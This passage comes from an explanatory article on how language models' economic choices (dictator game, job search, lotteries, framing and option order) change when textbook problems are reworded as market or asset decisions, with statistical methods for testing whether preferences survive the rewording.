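Another mistake concerns time. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, works through a well-known coin flip that multiplies the player's stake by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average result of one flip is

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05

so the expected gain is 5%. Someone who makes many such bets at once, each with its own stake, can expect a total gain of close to 5%.

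If the player leaves all her money in the game and flips again, one head and one tail, in either order, multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She loses 10% over the two rounds, or about 5% a round, because √0.9 ≈ 0.949. Over many flips, heads and tails come up about equally often, so her wealth almost certainly shrinks.

The average over all possible sequences still grows by 5% a round. If she starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, her expected wealth is about $13,150, because a few sequences end in enormous fortunes, but her median wealth is about 52 cents. She has about a 14% chance of finishing ahead, which requires at least 56 heads in the 100 flips.

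A prompt that turns the single flip into "an asset you hold, which rises by 50% or falls by 40% each year" changes the problem, because the returns now compound. A model could sensibly take the single bet with a small part of its money and refuse the asset. Abramowitz assumes that players want the highest long-run growth rate, which would make refusing the asset correct, but a player who cares only about expected wealth would hold it. To keep the original problem, the prompt should state a fixed stake and one cash settlement, with no option to reinvest.

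### The dictator game as a currency trade

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, is the fullest attempt to put textbook problems into market language. It tested ten open-weight models, from the small Mistral v0.3 to Llama 4 Maverick. Its method, called prompt masking, is to describe a problem in a new context while keeping its mathematical structure.

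They started with an unusual form of the dictator game. Player A offers a share p of a pot to player B. B can refuse, but then A keeps the whole pot, so a refusal never hurts A. To estimate how much a model dislikes inequality, they fitted this value function to its offers:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money A keeps. The parameter α measures A's dislike of having more than B, and β measures A's dislike of having less. When A offers less than half, each additional cent given to B shrinks the gap between them by two cents. Giving therefore increases the function's value only if α is greater than one half. Apart from random variation, the function predicts that A will offer either nothing or exactly half.

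For eight of the nine models with an estimate, α was between about 1.5 and 3.7. Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.17, and Gemma 3 so consistently offered nothing that its α could not be estimated. Cook and colleagues cite human values of about 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β. Studies of people usually swap the meanings of the two letters, but both human values are below 0.5, so most of the models look more averse to inequality than people under either convention.

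Some of this apparent aversion may come from models mistaking the game for the ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but it is irrelevant here. Gemma 3 also reasoned as if it were playing the ultimatum game, but it made tiny offers, betting that the other player would take something over nothing.

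The masked versions replace the pot with property and the offer with a discount. In one, an acquaintance or best friend wants to buy a traveller's yen. If the buyer accepts a discount of p, the traveller receives 1 − p of the yen's full dollar value, and if the buyer declines, she exchanges the yen for the full amount. In another, a landlord chooses a rent reduction, and in a third, a foreign exchange trader sells a position to an institutional buyer. The table shows estimated offers or discounts for a very small pot when the model gave no rationale. In the dictator game column, the model was advising player A.

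| Model | Dictator game | Yen for an acquaintance | Rent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 22% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Masking usually reduced what the models gave away, often by half or more. The table may understate this effect because the dictator game prompt told the model that player A wanted as many points as possible, which should have lowered the offers in that column. Cook and colleagues didn't estimate α again for the masked versions, but in their value function, a change from consistently offering half to consistently offering nothing would mean that α had fallen below one half.

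Based on their reading of the reasoning traces, they think masking works partly because it leads the models away from the academic literature. However, they don't report how often the models recognised the game before or after masking. Their prompts also differ in ways that a table of the payoffs would have shown.

The most important difference is who owns the money. In the original, two people must divide a pot that belongs to neither, so an even split is the obvious fair answer. In the yen version, the money belongs to the seller, so the obvious fair answer is the market rate. A model that gives fairness the same weight in both versions could offer half the pot and still charge full price for the yen.

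Gemma 3's results fit this explanation well. It gave nothing in the dictator game and no discount on the yen, but it offered a rent reduction of 13%. If masking had only stopped the model from drawing on the literature, so that it acted on self-interest, it should have offered the tenant nothing too. Modest rent reductions are normal, so the model may have answered with a typical figure. Phi 4's 53% discount on the yen fits neither explanation. Perhaps it tends to answer with about one half when asked for a number between 0 and 1.

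Closeness to the buyer seems to have mattered little. Cook and colleagues wrote some masks to suggest greater social distance, since people give less to strangers, but making the buyer a best friend instead of an acquaintance changed no model's discount by more than about two points.

Perspective mattered much more. In the ordinary dictator game, Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% when it played player A itself but only about 1% when it advised player A. Its offers fell to zero in the currency and foreign exchange versions, but it was also giving advice in those, so masking probably explains little of the drop. In another version of the rent problem, the model has to say how large a reduction the tenant should expect, which means predicting someone else's behaviour.

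Cook and colleagues also say they found the masks through a lot of trial and error while looking for ways to steer the models. A rewording written without that aim might change the offers less.

### Job search as the sale of an asset

Their second experiment is closer to a test of recognition, because the masks were meant to hide the source. It uses the McCall search model, a standard problem in labour economics. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit b and an offer of a permanent job at wage w. She can accept the job or wait for a better offer. Her *discount factor* δ is the value she puts on a dollar in the next period relative to a dollar now, and she should accept when

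w/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δE[v(w′)]

The left side is the value of earning w forever, and E[v(w′)] is the expected value of facing the next offer. A patient worker has a high δ and waits for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts shows how patient it is. The estimates account separately for the chance that everything ends in each period.

Cook and colleagues report that many models immediately identified the job-search prompt as the McCall problem, but don't say how many, so they wrote two masked versions of the prompt. In the asset version, the model owns a financial instrument that pays a dividend of b, and buyers offer a payment of w per period until the market collapses. In the goods version, the model sells one unit of a good with a reserve price of b. For the six models with estimates in all three versions, the table shows how much higher or lower the estimated δ was in the other two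 versions than in the asset version.

| Model | Job search | Sale of a good |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +0.24 | +0.01 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +0.46 | +0.05 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Phi 4 | −0.38 | −0.34 |

Four of the six models were more patient in the job-search version than in the asset version. Cook and colleagues tentatively suggest that this difference could show the effect of knowing the McCall model. If so, knowing the McCall model made Phi 4 less patient.

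The goods version helps test whether recognition of the job-search problem caused the gap. If it did, the goods and asset versions should agree with each other and differ from the original. Only Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.1 show that pattern. Phi 4 was about as impatient when selling a good as when looking for a job, so something about assets probably made it more patient in the asset version. It may also have recognised the problem in the goods version, but there are no recognition rates to check this.

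The prompts also differ in the information they give. The asset and job-search prompts give the distribution of future offers, while the goods prompt gives only the average and spread of past offers. All the prompts reward the total amount accumulated, which gives no reason to discount the future beyond the chance that the process ends, so δ should be 1. The models' average estimates of δ mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. These estimates may therefore reflect a rough rule for accepting offers more than a preference for early payment, and they cover only the runs to which a discount factor could be fitted.

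### Repeated games as a chief executive's decisions

Some results do hold when a problem is rewritten in business language. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied how three open-weight models form beliefs about an opponent in repeated two-player games. They used linear probes to estimate the opponent's strategy from a model's activations, and compared this estimate with what the model reported when asked. They then presented the same games as a chief executive's financial decisions, without changing the payoffs or the history of moves.

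The main findings held in the new setting. The probes gave more accurate estimates than the models' own reports, accuracy fell as the inference needed more steps, and the models' updating drifted away from the rules of probability as the games went on. The smaller models, however, became substantially worse at working out the opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues think the longer story may have used up capacity that these models needed for the inference.

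This result is encouraging for studying reasoning in realistic settings, but it bears only indirectly on recognition, because the experiment compared beliefs and belief updating across the two wordings, not choice shares. The payoffs in the main strategy test were also random numbers between 0 and 10, so most of the games had no well-known answer that the abstract wording could lead a model to recall. The drop in the smaller models' accuracy is still a warning that a longer market story could change choices just by being harder to follow.

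### Finance has its own textbooks

The main objection to asset framing is that it replaces one familiar literature with another. A model's training data includes discussions of the Allais paradox, but it also includes the standard lessons that investors should diversify, that nobody should risk money they can't afford to lose, and that a higher return compensates for higher risk. If the choice share changes when a problem is rewritten as an asset choice, the model may have switched from textbook answers to investment advice.

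Trading experiments provide some evidence that a market setting does not guarantee that models will avoid textbook answers. In an abstract for *Large Language Models in Experimental Economics* (2026), an Economic Science Association conference session, Henning, Ojha and colleagues describe a classic market design in which people trade an asset of known value and tend to produce bubbles and crashes. Language models mostly traded near the asset's fundamental value, which the abstract calls "textbook-rational". They may have calculated the value, or they may have known that the design is famous for bubbles. Cook and colleagues' masks for the job-search problem might also fail to prevent textbook answers, because they were adapted from published research on simulated traders.

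Factors unrelated to payoffs can also affect financial choices. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) gave eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, a series of choices between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad stock had a 25% chance. Zheng didn't tell the models which kind of stock they faced, but showed them its payoff after each of six choices so that they could infer the kind.

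The design has a clear benchmark. A good stock is worth $5 on average and a bad one −$5, so if q is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is

5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5

That is at least $3 when q is 80% or more. Starting from even odds, one $10 payoff raises q to 75% and a second raises it to 90%, so someone who cares only about expected value needs to see two before q is high enough.

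Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and asked it to describe what the picture brought to mind. Although the instructions stated that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, the models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones. Their stated probabilities hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. The effect persisted when Zheng renamed the stock and the bond "asset 1" and "asset 2", and it was weaker in the GPT-5 models.

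Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on negative ones.

Zheng didn't compare an asset version with a lottery version, so the experiment can't show that financial words shift choices. But it does show that a model can get an asset's odds right and still choose differently because of the mood of the surrounding text. So step four of the procedure, in which the model reports the payoffs, is necessary but can't establish that a market version is neutral. A story about a booming market and one about a market with nervous investors could have identical payoff sheets and still produce different choices.

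### Using several unrelated settings

The best way to answer the objection is to present the same lottery in several settings. It can be a contract, a farmer's choice between two seeds, a courier's choice between two routes with different bonuses, or a publisher's choice between two advances. These settings have the same payoffs and avoid the original wording, but they don't share the norms of investing.

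Suppose a model takes the sure amount in 80% of runs with the original wording. If the share is close to 50% for the contract, the seeds and the routes, recognition is a serious possibility. If it is 50% for the contract but about 80% for the seeds and the routes, the financial language is the more likely cause. Agreement among the new settings isn't conclusive, because they could share a bias, such as one towards caution, which most practical advice about money and livelihoods favours.

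How much agreement to expect depends on the problem. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic tasks, keeping the payoff structure the same and changing the story. For each task, they used some of the stories to fit a simple regression that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs. They then compared this regression with one fitted directly to a story they had left out. Their measure of the difference runs from 0, when the two regressions predict equally well by any standard, to 1.

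| Task | Average difference between stories |
|---|---|
| Choice between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Guessing game and two-by-two games | about 0.20 each |
| Public goods game | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game and trust game | 0.53 each |

For lotteries, results from some settings carry over well to others, so an asset version that disagrees with the rest is suspect. However, a model that always took the safer option would also score near zero, even though it ignored the payoffs. In the dictator and trust games, choices depended so much on the story that no single rewording could represent the problem, which fits the uneven results of Cook and colleagues' masks. Dong and colleagues treat details such as whether a player is an "Employee" or a "Participant" as irrelevant to the payoffs, but a model that gives weight to other people's interests might reasonably treat a colleague and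 a stranger differently.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average difference from 0.37 to 0.33. The difference fell most in the two-by-two games but rose in the ultimatum game, possibly because the models elaborated on whatever the story suggested about fairness. The study tested five models, none of them recent. DeepSeek-R1, the only one trained specifically to reason, was tested on three of the tasks, and its results were close to the most consistent on each.

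### Recognition and choice measured together

No published experiment appears to report both recognition rates and choices before and after rewriting a problem as a market choice, so there is little direct evidence on the central question. Cook et al., Sobotka et al. and Dong et al. all compared wordings but did not measure recognition.

Bin Tareaf came nearest to testing a market or asset version of a problem. He also ran his games with the same payoffs but a different cover story and different action labels, and recognition didn't predict behaviour in those versions either. However, the new cover stories weren't specifically about markets or assets.

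## Separating recognition from other effects of wording

A model may choose differently after a prompt is rewritten even if it still recognizes the problem. A version about assets may turn a gain into an avoided loss, list the options in another order, or introduce a subject that calls for different behavior. Researchers have measured each of these effects separately, some of them in problems with no well-known name, and several are large enough to be mistaken for an effect of recognition.

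### Gains and losses

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three choices between lotteries to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. One choice was between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a sure $3,500, and the loss version turned these amounts into losses. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were largely insensitive to this change and to the order of the options, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were sensitive to both. The leading reasoning models also chose much like someone who maximises expected value, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, compared with below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people.

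The result about losses is harder to interpret than it looks. Losing $3,500 is a different outcome from winning $3,500, so the loss version is a new problem and not a new description of the old one. Let g be the share of choices that go to the gamble when the amounts are gains, and l the share when they are losses. The score for consistency is

1 − average of |g − (1 − l)|

A chooser therefore gets a perfect score by switching options between the two versions. Someone who maximises expected value switches, because the gamble is worth $4,000 as a gain and −$4,000 as a loss. Someone who is always risk-averse takes the sure amount both times, so g and l are both 0 and the score for this pair is 0. Someone with the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky described takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss, and scores 1. This scoring may be why people came out as more consistent than the conversational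 models, a result that Ge and colleagues found surprising. A model that calculates expected values would probably also make the same choice after a pure rewording, but their experiment didn't test that.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) describe tests from November 2026 that changed only the wording of a problem. In each of their four scenarios, 600 people, hectares or other units were at risk, and the model chose between saving a third for certain and a gamble that might save everything or nothing. Each scenario had one version that described what would be saved and another that described what would be lost. All six models chose the safe option less often in the loss version. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 points (Llama 4 Maverick).

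The two studies agree about conversational models, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were sensitive to wording in both. Their results can't confirm each other on reasoning models, because Chandramouli and Gernand asked every model to answer directly and switched off Gemini's reasoning. The human results also look different. Among 198 students, those who had read little beyond the scenario chose the safe option 69% of the time with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. But the students saw each scenario in only one wording, with the two gain scenarios first, so topic and fatigue could explain some of the gap.

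In some of their runs, the models could read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and the gaps usually shrank. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in every scenario except a disease outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain", where they chose it in 73% and 66% of runs. That scenario is close to the 1981 disease problem, in which most people who read about deaths chose the gamble, so the models may have been repeating a known result. The mention of deaths could also have made them choose the safe option less often on its own. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation.

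The two outbreak versions may mean slightly different things to a reader, since one gives only the number saved and the other only the number who die. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, cites research by David Mandel in which the human framing effect largely disappeared once he accounted for how people interpret such numbers. A good control is to state in both versions that 200 people are saved and 400 die.

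Wording can still affect reasoning models. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. The prompts gave either the probability of success or the matching probability of failure, and the model had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed in 32% of cases overall, and in 33% for GPT-5 and also for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been insensitive in the lottery experiment. It switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In a smaller test with three models, putting the probabilities into one standard form cut the changes from 34% to 7%.

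A model could calculate an answer for the lotteries but not for the requests for advice. Reasoning models may therefore ignore wording mainly when they can calculate the answer. That would make their preferences harder to measure, because preferences show most clearly in choices that arithmetic can't decide.

Both wordings of a rewritten lottery should give every payoff and probability, including the chance of getting nothing. If the original problem depends on gains and losses, the researcher should also write several gain and several loss versions of the asset text, since Jev's framing effect changed direction between two versions of the same problem. Across Chandramouli and Gernand's paraphrases, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

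### Option order and labels

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two actions. One player wins the larger prize if the actions match, and the other wins it if they differ. In the balanced version, the larger prize is always twice the smaller one, so neither action is better unless a player can predict the opponent. In equilibrium, each player picks each action half the time.

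Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, using three pairs of letters as labels, assigning the letters to the actions both ways, and listing the actions in both orders. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering as the player who wants a match, it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half the prompts, so the model chose each one exactly 50% of the time. That figure alone would suggest that the model was playing the equilibrium, although its choice was completely predictable in every prompt. The other five models chose the first-listed action in at least 96% of replies.

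This is compatible with the finding that reasoning models hardly responded to order in Ge and colleagues' study, because order mattered mainly when the payoffs gave no reason to choose. Ge and colleagues used lotteries with different expected values, so a model that calculated those values always had a reason to prefer one. When Foster raised the prize for matching on one action to eight times the base amount, the models chose that action in at least 95% of replies, wherever it appeared in the list.

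Labels mattered most when the models answered immediately. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 points less often when it was labeled J than when it was labeled F, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

Balancing the order stops it from favouring one option on average, but the average can still mislead. In this invented example, a researcher records how often a model takes the risky option when it comes first and when it comes second:

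| Wording | Risky option first | Risky option second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Asset | 100% | 10% | 55% |

The model has mostly stopped responding to the payoffs and started picking whichever option comes first, perhaps because the asset text is harder to follow. This raises the average by 25 points, even though the model takes the risky option less often than before when it comes second. The higher average could be mistaken for a greater taste for risk, so choice shares should be reported separately for each order, even when the order is random. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), for example, used one of six letter pairs in each game and changed the order of the options at random from round to round.

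The instruction about how to answer must also stay the same. In experiments by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round of the named prisoner's dilemma when it had to reply with only an action, but defected almost every time when instructed to reason step by step first.

### Subject matter and language

Payne tested whether the subject of a decision changes the effect of gain and loss wording. He wrote new scenarios in which a leader, coach, executive or employee chose among a safe option, a moderate risk and a large risk, each with an expected value of half a point. Five models answered each version 25 times, and Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 in order of risk. The table shows the average score with loss wording minus the average with gain wording, averaged here over the five models.

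| Scenario | Difference in risk score |
|---|---|
| Sports championship | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 |
| Naval crisis | +0.32 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 |
| Business merger | −0.03 |
| Trade route | −0.04 |
| Career change | −0.51 |

The largest framing effect by far in Payne's study came from a civilian scenario, the sports championship, and the career scenario had a sizeable effect in the opposite direction. Payne's main finding, that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, does hold for the comparison between the two English-language military confrontations and the business merger. Reasoning didn't prevent these effects, since o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking showed much the same pattern as the other models.

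Some of these differences are sensible responses to facts that changed along with the wording. In the gain version of the championship, the game is tied with two minutes left. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so the coach has good reason to gamble. The loss version of the career scenario mentions widespread layoffs, which makes a guaranteed job more attractive.

The framing effect in Payne's scenarios ranged from very large to nothing depending on the subject, and it nearly vanished in the business merger, the scenario closest to asset framing. These scenarios were new, so business language can apparently remove a framing effect even when there is no famous problem to disguise, much as finance wording can introduce its own norms. If a researcher rewrote the disease problem as a merger and found that gain and loss wording no longer mattered, that would not by itself show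 that the model had been reproducing the 1981 result.

Payne argues that this variation rules out simple memorisation of the literature, because a model that had learned "gamble when losing" would do so in every scenario. The argument has some force, but a model could also apply a memorised finding only where the story resembles the published examples. Payne also tested symbolic versions, which replaced the stories with formal notation. GPT-4o and o3 called the options equivalent in nearly every run. In one of these runs, o3 mentioned prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of gains and losses, but still answered that the options were equivalent. This is only weak evidence that recognition has no effect, because o3 used a linear value function, under which equal expected values imply indifference.

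Changing the language of the prompt can have even larger effects. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked six older models to decide whether a user should accept money for waiting an hour. Llama 3.3 accepted about €1 in English and €6 in French, but in Chinese it accepted only amounts above €1,000. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma often reversed their behaviour when the language switched between English and Vietnamese. Translation is therefore a poor way to disguise a textbook problem.

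Cedro and colleagues found that a single space in the prompt determined whether Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted one offer. Some models also tended to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, although they accepted nearby sums. These refusals are another reason to change a lottery's amounts in both wordings, not only in the new one.

Financial prose also tends to replace numbers with words such as "likely". Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, offered models a choice between a "likely" prize and the same prize with a stated probability, and looked for the probability at which the model favoured neither. It was 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, about 50% for GPT-5-mini and 5% for Qwen2.5-7B, while people take "likely" to mean about 80%. A model that avoids unknown odds would also produce a low figure, so these figures may not show how it interprets the word. Replacing the numbers in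 a set of lotteries with words also changed the risk attitudes that Wang and colleagues estimated, so a rewritten lottery should keep its percentages.

### Crossing the wording with the name

These controls remove known differences between two texts, but no researcher can list every difference between a lottery and a contract. A better approach is to keep the asset wording and restore recognition, most simply by telling the model the problem's name.

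The design has four cells, with the original and the asset wording each presented with and without a sentence that names the problem. For the choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, that sentence could be "This is the first choice in Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem." The versions without it need a neutral sentence of similar length in its place.

The table shows invented results for how often a model takes the risky option.

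| | Name given | Name withheld | Effect of giving the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | 30% | 35% | −5 |
| **Asset wording** | 33% | 55% | −22 |
| **Effect of the asset wording** | +3 | +20 | |

The share rises by 25 points between the named original and the unnamed asset version. Adding the name back to the asset version lowers the share by 22 points, even though the wording about contracts stays the same. If the norms of investing had caused the rise, the share should have stayed near 55%.

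The small effect of the name in the original wording supports the same conclusion, because the name adds little information if the model already recognises the text. If the name only made the model more cautious, it should have lowered both shares by a similar amount, and a share of 35% could have fallen by much more than 5 points. The evidence for recognition is therefore the difference between the two name effects, 22 − 5 = 17 points.

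That difference needs many runs, because it combines the random error of four shares. With n runs per cell and shares p₁ to p₄, its standard error is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄))/n]

With 100 runs per cell, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points, so a difference of 17 could be due to chance. With 400 runs, it falls to about 9 points. The researcher should spread these runs over several asset texts and both option orders.

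Recognition rates make the test stricter. Suppose that, in fresh conversations, the model identifies the problem in 90% of runs with the unnamed original and 15% with the unnamed asset version. Assume also that it always knows the problem when the prompt gives the name. In the asset wording, the name then raises recognition by 85 percentage points and lowers the risky share by 22, so the estimated effect of recognition is

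−22/0.85 ≈ −26 points

The original wording raises recognition by 75 percentage points compared with the asset wording. That should lower the risky share by about 0.75 × 26 ≈ 19 points, from 55% to about 36%. The observed share is 35%, which leaves almost nothing for other features of the wording to explain.

If the model instead already recognised the unnamed asset version in 85% of runs, adding the name could produce recognition in at most another 15%, and so could lower the share by at most 15 points through recognition. At least 7 points of a 22-point fall would have to come from something else.

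### Names as hints

The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that a name affects the choice only by making the model recognise the problem. The name also signals that someone is asking a textbook question, and perhaps which answer they expect. This objection is serious because Hsu and Arnesen found that models respond to the stated purpose of a test.

False names can help separate recognition from other effects of wording. An invented name, such as "the Marlow choice problem", suggests a textbook exercise but has no published answer. The name of a different famous problem suggests a different answer. For example, the prompt could call the problem the second choice in the common ratio problem, where most people took the riskier option. The following table continues the hypothetical example and gives the share of risky choices that each explanation predicts for the asset version.

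| What the true name does | True name | Invented name | Wrong famous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the model recall this problem's answer | 33% | About 55% | About 55% |
| Shows that this is a textbook exercise | 33% | About 33% | About 33% |
| Hints at an answer, whether or not it fits | 33% | About 55% | Above 55% |

A real model may do some of each. If the prompt gives the wrong famous name, the model may also detect the mismatch, identify the actual problem and answer that instead. The share would then fall towards 33% because of recognition, although the table lists such a fall as an effect of the exercise format. A model that detects the mismatch may also infer that it is being tested. The researcher should therefore search the reasoning traces for corrections of the name and report those runs separately.

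False names also can't rule out that the original wording resembles an exercise even without a name. To test this, the researcher needs an unpublished lottery, such as a choice between a sure $1,985 and a 73% chance of $2,900, where the gamble's expected value is about 7% above the sure amount, as in the famous problem. She writes it once in the style of a textbook and once as a contract. If the share of risky choices again rises by about 20 points in the contract version, the model is responding to the style of the text, and recognition of the famous problem isn't needed to explain the original result.

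## Judging whether a preference survives the rewording

A new wording can change some parts of a preference but not others. At a minimum, the model should still pick the same option more often than the alternative. The full ranking may also survive if there are more than two options, and the strength of the preference may survive too. Researchers measure strength as a choice share, the odds of one option against another, or a sum of money. They can also fit a formula to many choices and check whether an estimated parameter, such as the degree of risk aversion, stays the same.

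What needs to stay the same after rewording depends on how the model's choices will be used. A firm that lets a model pick between two suppliers mainly needs the model to prefer the same one. An economist who puts a model's estimated risk aversion into a simulation needs that parameter to stay the same, and it can change even if every choice she checked did not.

### Comparing two choice shares

Suppose a model takes a sure payment over a gamble in 80 of 100 runs with the original wording and in 55 of 100 runs with a contract wording. The difference is 25 percentage points, and its standard error is

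√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.064

The 95% interval for the drop, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is about 12 to 38 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The odds of taking the sure payment fell from 4 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, so the preference weakened. The model may still prefer the sure payment, but we can't tell from these data, because the 95% interval for 55 out of 100 is about 45% to 65%, which includes 50%.

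Showing that a preference survived takes more data than showing that it changed. A small experiment can easily miss a large change, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the preference survived. A better approach is to choose a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and to claim survival only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. If the model chooses an option in 80% of runs under one wording and 78% under the other, 100 runs per wording give an interval from −9 to 13 points, which extends beyond the margin. With 400 runs per wording, the interval runs from −4 to 8 points, which is within it.

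Choice shares close to 0% or 100% can hide a difference in preference between wordings. A model might take a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 in every run of both wordings and still value the gamble differently in each. The researcher can check this by lowering the sure amount until the model switches to the gamble. If it switches at $2,900 in the lottery wording and at $2,400 in the contract wording, its certainty equivalent is $500 lower in the contract wording.

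### Why more runs can't replace more prompts

The interval of 12 to 38 points covers only the randomness in repeated runs of two particular texts. Another contract text might have given 70% instead of 55%. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, express this by splitting a model's answer to a question c into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting preference + δ(c) + ε

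The last term, ε, varies from run to run, and averaging over many runs makes it negligible. The middle term, δ(c), is a discrepancy specific to the question, so repeating the question does not remove it.

If σ is the standard deviation of the choice share between equivalent wordings and v is the average variance between runs of the same wording, the standard error of an average over m wordings with n runs each is

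√(σ²/m + v/(mn))

If the average share is 70% and σ is 15 points, v is about 0.19. A thousand runs of one wording then give a standard error of about 15 points. Splitting the thousand runs evenly across 20 wordings reduces the standard error to less than 4 points.

The original wording of a famous problem is a single text, so the researcher can't draw 20 versions of it, but she can compare its share with the spread among the new wordings. An original share of 80% stands out if 20 contract texts give shares between 45% and 65%, but not if their shares range from 35% to 90%.

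In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured how much results varied when they repeated the same prompt and when they changed it. Models chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and the researchers used these choices to estimate each model's certainty equivalent. When they repeated the same prompt, the estimate for Claude Opus 5 had a standard deviation of about 0.3 tokens. Showing the eleven sure amounts together instead of in separate prompts changed the estimate by almost 1.5 tokens. Across 37 rewrites that kept the same information, the estimate varied by about 0.9 tokens, even after the researchers set aside the most variable fifth. Anyone who repeated only one prompt would have greatly overestimated the precision of the result.

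Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 hardly changed under any of these variations. (Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the more stable model, but higher numbers on their measures mean less stability.)

### Reading utilities from logits

Buchanan and Foster measure strength of preference more directly. They ask a model to choose between two assets by answering with a single letter. In their example, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Neither choice is a mistake. A common formula in finance values an asset at its mean return minus half of λ times its variance, where λ measures risk aversion. With returns written as decimals, A and B are equally good when

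0.05 − ½λ(0.01) = 0.12 − ½λ(0.04)

which gives λ = 0.07/0.015, or about 4.7. An investor with a lower λ takes B, and one with a higher λ takes A.

The model computes a logit for each letter. If the gap is the logit of B minus the logit of A, the probability that it answers B rather than A is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−gap/temperature))

Economists use the same equation for human choices. They assume that each option has a utility, that random noise is added to it, and that the person picks the option with the highest total. They have to infer the utilities from the person's choices. With an open-weight model, researchers can read the logits directly, and Buchanan and Foster treat these as utilities.

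The equation also shows why a choice share means little without the temperature. A gap of 0.2 gives B a probability of 55% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 0.1, although the preference is the same.

A logit also reflects the model's liking for a letter or a position. To remove this, Buchanan and Foster present every menu twice with the assets swapped. A bias towards the first position has the same sign in both versions, while the preference between the assets changes sign, so half the difference between the two gaps leaves only the preference. They then fit the corrected gaps to a utility function

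V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A larger β means more risk aversion. A second parameter, κ, gives the number of logits per unit of utility, and so measures how decisive the model is. For models that don't reveal their logits, the researchers estimated both parameters from repeated choices.

In the example menu, B's expected return is 7 points higher than A's, and its σ² + μ² is 544, compared with 125 for A. The two assets are therefore equally good when β = 7/419, or about 0.017. All twelve models had a lower β, so the fitted function predicts that they all favour B. But the predicted probability of choosing B is only about 55% for Ministral 3, compared with more than 99.9% for Gemma 4.

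### Six tests of consistency

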